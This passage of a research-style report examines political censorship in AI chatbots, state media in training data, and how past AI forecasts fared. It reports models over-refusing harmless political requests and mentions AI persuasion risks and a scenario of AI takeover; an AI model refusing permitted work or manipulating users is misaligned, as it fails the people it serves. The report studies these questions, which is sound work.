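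The Board could not determine the cause but suggested biases in the training data or companies' concerns about liability (Fortune, 2026). The models' explanations included safety and the possibility that criticism was illegal, and laws against insulting a monarch often appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. These explanations are weak evidence about the cause because a model's account of its own refusal may be wrong.

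### Telling censorship from caution

A safety refusal is supposed to depend on the harm an answer could do, while political censorship depends on whom or what the answer is about. One practical test is therefore to change the country in a request. Organising a petition is riskier for the petitioners in Shanghai than in Atlanta, but it is no more dangerous to anyone else, so refusing to help only in Shanghai would suggest censorship.

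Researchers can also vary how provocative the question is. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that Chinese models refused even the plain factual question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more often as the questions became more provocative, as one would expect of a model trained to avoid harm.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 true claims critical of China to test whether models refuse claims because they are false or because of their subject. Ten of 19 models treated these claims much like other political material. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of the China claims but only 70% of harmless political claims, so its refusals reflect general caution about politics rather than a rule about China.

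People who defend these practices have different arguments for each:

- **Political restrictions.** The Chinese rules cite social stability and national unity, and the testing standard lists subversion alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. A defender could add that a chatbot with millions of users resembles a broadcaster, and many democracies regulate broadcasters. The main objection is that the officials whom the rules protect from criticism also decide what counts as a violation.
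- **Safety refusals.** Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a company that provides them bears some responsibility. The cost is that cautious models also refuse harmless requests.
- **Ordinary moderation.** Most people want somebody to remove spam and abuse, and users who dislike one platform's rules can try another. That argument is weaker when nearly everyone they know uses the same platform.

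A model's refusal to write a flyer about Thailand's king is difficult to classify. It might keep a user in Bangkok out of prison, but it doesn't help a user in Brisbane, and the model often lacks the information to determine where the user is. Writing the flyer with a warning about Thai law would serve both users better than refusing.

### State media in training data

A government can also influence a model through its training text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, contain passages that match state-coordinated news. These make up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share was as high as 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Much of this text reaches the dataset through ordinary websites that repeat official wording,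 so a developer can't remove it just by blocking state newspapers.

In an experiment described in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), researchers continued training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on documents from state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect. This is good evidence that training on state-coordinated media caused the shift, although documents added at the end of training may affect a model more than the same documents scattered through trillions of words.

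Researchers can't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In a separate comparison, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, Osmonbekov reports. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Together with the retraining experiment, the language comparison is strong evidence that state media caused the gap, though it isn't proof on its own because Chinese speakers might write more favourably about their government for other reasons.

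The effect could be larger in languages with little text from sources other than state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in a large web dataset. The figure for Chinese was only 0.2%, partly because Chinese has so much other text and partly because the researchers counted only pages on state outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere.

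These figures include both independent public broadcasters and state-controlled outlets. Controlled outlets made up 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about 10% of all the Uyghur pages. The label also doesn't identify which state is involved. It covers the US government agency behind Radio Free Asia, which the media monitor supplying the labels reclassified as controlled in 2025.

Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%. Their share of state-media pages rose sharply after 2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked the web crawlers that collect training data. Broadcasters that block crawlers to protect their journalism from AI companies may therefore leave future models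 with a larger proportion of state-controlled news.

State media can also affect a model that has already been trained, if it searches for documents before it answers. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which country disputed territories belong to. Giving four models articles from a country's state media shifted their answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. With articles from all the rival claimants, the models' answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the measure of accuracy. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may evaluate sources better.

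Some developers try to remove state propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so the state's position looks like a consensus on the Russian web. Choosing what to filter is also a political judgement, but the original text stays online and other developers can choose differently.

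### What weakens censorship

Open-weight models are the most obvious way around a restricted chatbot. A person who runs one privately avoids the company's filters, and if they downloaded the model beforehand, it keeps working through an internet shutdown. To limit this, China's standard requires commercial services on phones and computers to have a keyword filter on the device and a log that the device can upload later. The standard can't do much about a copy that somebody runs without a service provider.

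Anyone with the weights and enough skill can also retrain a model to stop refusing. But this doesn't add facts that the developer left out or undo the effect of state media on the model's answers. The model may give the official account instead of refusing.

Translation helps users get around censorship in some cases. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered the conversation in Chinese. A user could ask in English and have another model translate the answer. But Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected refusals much more than the language of the question did. Translation is probably more useful against slanted training data than against refusals the developer deliberately trained in. Translation also helps censors, who can use the same models to read languages they don't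 speak.

Competition pushes companies to censor less only if customers can switch to another model and have a reason to. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, which protects Chinese companies from much of this pressure at home. Abroad, users can easily switch from a model that refuses to one that doesn't. DeepSeek once refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would notice that refusal at once, but a slightly slanted answer is harder to notice, so competition will probably reduce refusals more than slant.

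### Capability, law and political will

A forecaster can use capability trends to estimate what a censor could do. It is fairly safe to predict that almost any government will be able to afford to use models to read every public post, including images and text in most written languages, if prices keep falling and models keep improving. Better models should also reduce the false alarms that make automated censorship unpopular, which could make it easier for a government to sustain and harder for the public to notice.

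Capability is much less useful for predicting which subjects a government will forbid, or whether it will censor them at all. The Chinese models in the classification test could already distinguish criticism from organising, but they still refused much of the criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that AI censorship would help split the internet into separate ideological camps. He now thinks this didn't happen partly because technology companies became less willing to take sides (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

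The share of state media in future training data also depends partly on whether independent publishers license their work to AI companies or keep blocking them. A forecast based on model quality would miss these legal and commercial factors.

Political will can change quickly, as it did in Bangladesh. The government routinely cut internet access during opposition protests until an uprising removed the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. The country later had its first year without a shutdown since 2016 and made the largest gain of any country in Freedom House's survey. The new authorities still suppressed support for Hasina's party, and more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges in May 2026. Forecasters could not have predicted the improvement or its limits from trends in the price or accuracy of models.

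## How past forecasts turned out

In 2021 Steinhardt paid a group of professional forecasters to predict how well AI models would score on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The best model scored 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

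Forecasters made similar errors in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and AI specialists about 25%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. AI models achieved that score in July 2025.

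Extending the trend helps, but the resulting forecast can still be too low. In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then just under five hours, and extending the growth since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

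Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. Even at METR's original doubling time of seven months, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to 32 hours by December, though the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would grow to only 14. Horizons that long are difficult to measure, so even this unusually precise forecast may be hard to score exactly.

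Cotra also listed ten tasks, half with about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and half with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status in August:

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
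| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

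Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The list of milestones probably makes AI look slightly more capable than it is, because Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, and models tend to do better on such tasks. Models seem to have every skill needed to organise a birthday party, which was also on the list, but Cotra could not find a case of one doing so from start to finish.

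### Forecasts that were too high

Cotra had made the opposite mistake a year earlier, overestimating 2025 scores on every benchmark in a survey except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But Cotra underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was also too optimistic about benchmarks. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the quantities in the scenario had changed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace overall. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead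 of $18 billion.

By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted speed, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from a change in method, because the later grading dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly. The February result also depended on how the graders averaged. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean pace of 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. About three quarters of the predicted speed is a fair summary, but a more precise figure would be meaningless.

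### One survey with both kinds of question

The fairest comparison between forecasts of capability and of social effects comes from people who made both at the same time. In the survey that Cotra took, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results. The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so 1 is a perfect forecast and 2 means that the quantity rose twice as much as expected:

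| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annual revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
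| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The two social forecasts were the worst; one was too high and the other too low. Comparing them with the test score forecasts is a little unfair, because a score can't pass 100%, which limits how far a forecast can be wrong, and revenue has no such limit. The survey also gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, and the better figure of $6.4 billion would have helped. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

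The respondents were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Three quarters of them thought that if AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people, it would have at least a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. They unsurprisingly expected the public to share their concern, but it is more surprising that they underestimated how much customers would pay.

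The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecasts for three of them were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each question. Three related questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill.

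The fourth area was persuasion, where the median forecaster gave a 40% chance of a rise. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so these forecasts cannot be checked.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026, which come due on 31 December, include ranges for social outcomes. The median forecast for the three companies' combined annual revenue is $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Cotra also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the main problem, and optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four percentage points.

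### Kokotajlo's scenario, claim by claim

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible story he could for 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. Kokotajlo reviewed the result this year in an interview with Collier. The marks below draw on the original text, that review and the evidence on each effect:

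| Claim, and the year in the story | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sell chatbots that are fun but erratic (2022), and the hype becomes "insane" (2023) | ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 | Right |
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year (2023) | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Roughly right |
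| The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs (2024) | American controls began in late 2022 | Right, but dated too late |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| AI assistants do serious economic work (2026) | Agents write code and browse the web | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots (2026) | OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users | Right, but too low |
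| AI has not accelerated world GDP growth (2026) | No clear acceleration, though full figures for 2026 don't exist yet | Probably right |
| AI-assisted fake accounts boost much of the political content on social media (2024) | Most known campaigns are small | Probably wrong |
| Neural networks scan posts and images for a growing list of forbidden things (2024) | States and companies use such systems | Right |
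| Companies train feeds and chatbots to change users' opinions (2024) | No public evidence | Undecidable |
| The internet splits into four territories with their own censorship and propaganda (2026) | Left and right still share the main Western platforms | Wrong |

Being right about some of these claims deserves more credit than being right about others. Platforms were already scanning posts in 2021, and predicting that growth will not change is usually safe. Predicting useful agents five years ahead was much harder.

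Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI agents, but not how companies would build them. In the story, developers train language models on games, above all Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and the models reach the level of human experts in 2025. An AI called Cicero did that in 2022, though only against people who didn't know they were playing a machine. Companies instead built the agents of 2025 by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo also expected assistants to play video games with their owners, and told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side. Processing the images is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

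*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) had already graded the first three years of the story. It divided them into 35 claims and marked 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. (These are sums of the yearly counts, because the published totals are two short.) The share fully right fell from seven of nine in 2022 to five of ten in 2023 and seven of 16 in 2024. The obvious explanation is that later years are harder to predict, but the 2024 chapter also contains most of the material on propaganda and censorship. The grader's impression was that the technical claims had been more accurate than the claims about society, and that the story had, if anything, underestimated what models could do.

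These marks are less reliable than they look, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The grader found the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier counts it as a miss. The grader also thought the claim that chatbots had already captured most of their likely users was among the worst. A commenter thought it was exactly right, but ChatGPT's later growth supports the grader's view.

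### Whether the propaganda prediction failed

Kokotajlo's verdict has changed over time. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he was a little less worried about propaganda, but he wasn't sure why and thought it was too early to judge. In early 2025 he noted that the separate internet built by Mormons in his story had "totally" not happened, but that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had started Truth Social, so perhaps things were on track after all. By 2026 he thought he had "basically missed this".

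He usually explains the miss by saying that governments, companies and political campaigns adopted the technology more slowly than he had feared. He gave that answer in the interview but then doubted it, saying he was confused and wanted to think more. He also explains the miss by changes in politics. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to him to be using moderation to favour the left, and his forecast assumed that this trend and a backlash from the right would continue. Such moderation then became less popular, and some companies moved towards Trump.

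Training a chatbot to change opinions is also technically difficult, because the company would have to measure whether each user's opinion had changed and feed the result back into training. Kokotajlo called this a substantial problem, especially for a company like OpenAI, which has less information about its users' lives than Google does. He doesn't think companies are doing it, partly because no employee has come forward to report it.

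Kokotajlo is still very unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda has been. It might be as large as he predicted without anyone realising, or small enough to ignore. He admits that he judges public opinion by reading Reddit comments, which bots could easily distort.

The first possibility is hard to accept for the story as a whole, because people would have noticed separate email services, payment systems and social networks for each ideology, even if they missed a subtle slant in what they read. That part of the prediction was wrong. The subtle slant can't be confirmed or ruled out, but evidence from the known campaigns makes it unlikely at the scale he described.

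At least one objection at the time was good. The story said most Americans got their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, pointed out that many Americans over 40 rely on television, radio and print. Kokotajlo then added a note conceding that he had probably exaggerated. A propagandist on social media could not reach those people, no matter how good the model was.

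### Barnes on persuasion

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, made a more cautious forecast in late 2021. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives three kinds of system and the chance that each would become technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan over long periods:

| System | What it would do to about half of the people who tried it | Chance |
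|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Become their most trusted source for days, even though they knew it might be lying | 15% |
| Companion | Influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser on things they can't check, and filter what they read | 30% |

Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". They are also almost impossible to score, because they describe what somebody could build rather than what anyone did build, and they depend on the date of another capability that is hard to define.

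The reasoning has lasted better. Barnes doubted that short conversations with strangers would change important behaviour, since evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, and noted that only about 5% of Americans had switched parties between 2011 and 2017. Barnes saw a larger danger in prolonged contact, because friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and an AI could give everyone as much attention as a friend or partner does. The eight-week field experiment found very little effect, but it tested only a weak version of this idea, since eight weeks is much shorter than most close relationships.

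The essay also described how things might look five years later, which is now. In the middle scenario, assistants learn from users' feedback to give strong arguments for what each user already believes. CITP's audit before the midterms found a slight tendency of this kind in ChatGPT. In the pessimistic scenario, 30% of young single people regularly talk to an AI companion, and authoritarian states spend billions of dollars on AI propaganda. A survey could check the figure for AI companions, but only the states know how much they spend on propaganda.

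A commenter replied that Barnes had focused on exotic possibilities, and offered a duller scenario in which, by 2026, AI would make censorship a hundred times cheaper and double the effect of propaganda. An hour a week of content that used to move a person 2 percentile points along the political spectrum would then move them 4.

The censorship figure looks reasonable as a claim about capability, since even a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would cut the number of human reviewers needed about 90-fold. The propaganda figure looks wrong for articles, since those on the Russian-backed site DCWeekly were no more persuasive after the site adopted AI. The commenter also wanted researchers to track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time, but good data of that kind were not available for this section.

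Other commenters argued about advertising. One said direct marketing had proved that certain arguments can persuade people on a large scale. Another replied that rigorous studies find tiny effects, citing one that covered 2.2 billion Google advertisements, and asked three times for opposing evidence. The answer was the long history of A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of an advertisement. These tests show which version works better, but the better one may still persuade almost nobody, as when it doubles the number of buyers from one in 10,000 people to two.

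### Why the two records differ

Forecasts of capability have not always been better than forecasts of real-world outcomes. On MATH, the gain in the first year was about 7.5 times what Steinhardt's forecasters had expected, a larger error than the one on revenue in the 2025 survey. Capability forecasters now have longer trends to extend and more practice. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world outcomes partly because they had poorer data. If so, social forecasts could improve in the same way.

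Even so, forecasts of social effects have a worse record at present, and the best explanation is that forecasters do a poor job of accounting for what people will be willing to do and how many will adopt a tool. Leaving these factors out or guessing them should produce large errors in both directions, and it has. Forecasters underestimated how many people would use chatbots and how much customers would pay, and overestimated how much success propagandists would have. People quickly take up a tool that is useful to them, but propagandists first have to find an audience for messages that mainly serve the sender.

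Kokotajlo did consider what companies would be willing to do. His mistake was to assume that their politics would continue in the direction they were going in 2021. Corporate politics reversed within about three years, whereas computing power and test scores have kept to their trends for years at a time.

Poor measurement also explains some of the difference. It is why nobody could resolve the persuasion question or decide some of the claims in Kokotajlo's story. AI Futures Project now calls its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest predictive error, but wonders whether it chose a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago and the survey it used shows no rise. Forecasters who blame the measure after a miss deserve some suspicion, but Cotra had called a very similar poll awkward in January, before the result was known. That poll asks people to name the single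 most important problem, so AI could rise from twentieth place to third in most people's minds without changing their answers.

Better measurement would settle the forecasts that can't be judged now, but it wouldn't make the plainly wrong ones right. Forecasters missed revenue by a factor of two even though it is easy to measure, and the internet has clearly not split into the predicted four territories.

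The remaining explanation is that the effects are merely delayed. This is quite plausible for work, because firms take years to reorganise. It fits Kokotajlo's propaganda claims less well, since several of his technical and political predictions came true early. AI learned to play the game Diplomacy well three years earlier than he predicted, and the chip controls came two years early, so the means for the effects he predicted were available in time. A delayed effect should also show some movement in the predicted direction, but Western technology companies moved away from the partisan censorship he expected.

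*AI 2027* has a similar miss that could be a matter of timing. The August review found its account of automated coding in early 2026 very accurate. *AI 2027* also predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a priority, which had apparently not happened. It still might, but forecasters who call a prediction late should give a new date so that it can still be proved wrong.

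### Stories and probabilities

Most numerical forecasts address a narrow question, such as whether a score will pass 80% by December, while a scenario like Kokotajlo's contains dozens of claims and no probabilities. He regards the two as complementary, and told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. If a scenario made 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, about 28 would come true on average. The chance that all 35 would is about 0.04%, so getting something wrong is not enough reason to reject a scenario.

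Writing a forecast as a story is mainly useful for finding questions nobody has thought to ask. Kokotajlo wrote about chatbots discussing their own feelings because he had reached 2026 and had to decide what they would say when users asked. He predicted that companies would not be able to keep them flatly denying that they had feelings, and he now thinks this was partly right. Writing out each step can also expose a gap in an idea that sounded plausible, or make a strange idea look more reasonable. Two people who disagree about a "fast takeoff" may also find, after writing out the steps, that they were imagining the same events.

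A forecast written as a story can't be given a Brier score, so the grader has to decide what counts as a claim, how hard it was to predict and whether a near miss is a hit. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. *AI 2027* avoids part of the problem by including numbers and dates, which let its authors estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story. This method assumes that events will follow the same course as the story, only faster or slower, so it gives no warning if they are about to take a different one.

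The two approaches work well together. A forecaster can write the scenario first, then give each important claim in it a probability and a date. If Kokotajlo had put 40% on the separate internets and 90% on hundreds of millions of chatbot users, readers could now tell whether he was confident in his failed forecast about propaganda or was only guessing.

### Judging by one famous success

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that "He got it all right", then lists exceptions, including its predictions about propaganda. Readers who remember only the praise will trust his social forecasts more than the record justifies.

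The story is also famous because it did well. If 100 people had each written a scenario in 2021 with a 5% chance of looking this good by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%. Few people wrote anything so detailed, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a better scenario of their own from the same year, though he says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right.

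Kokotajlo never published his unfinished draft for 2027, in which AI took over, with the world completely transformed between 2027 and 2029. He has said that the same underlying trends produced both the published and unpublished parts. His success in forecasting chatbots and agents is some evidence for those trends, but weak evidence about a takeover, which depends on many things that the first five years did not test. When Collier asked how much the record should count in favour of his later forecasts, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

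*AI 2027* is a better test of his judgement than the earlier story, because thousands of people read it before anyone knew how it would turn out. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, tests Aschenbrenner's judgement in the same way. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade. The scorecard also states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for either side to change the criteria in 2027.
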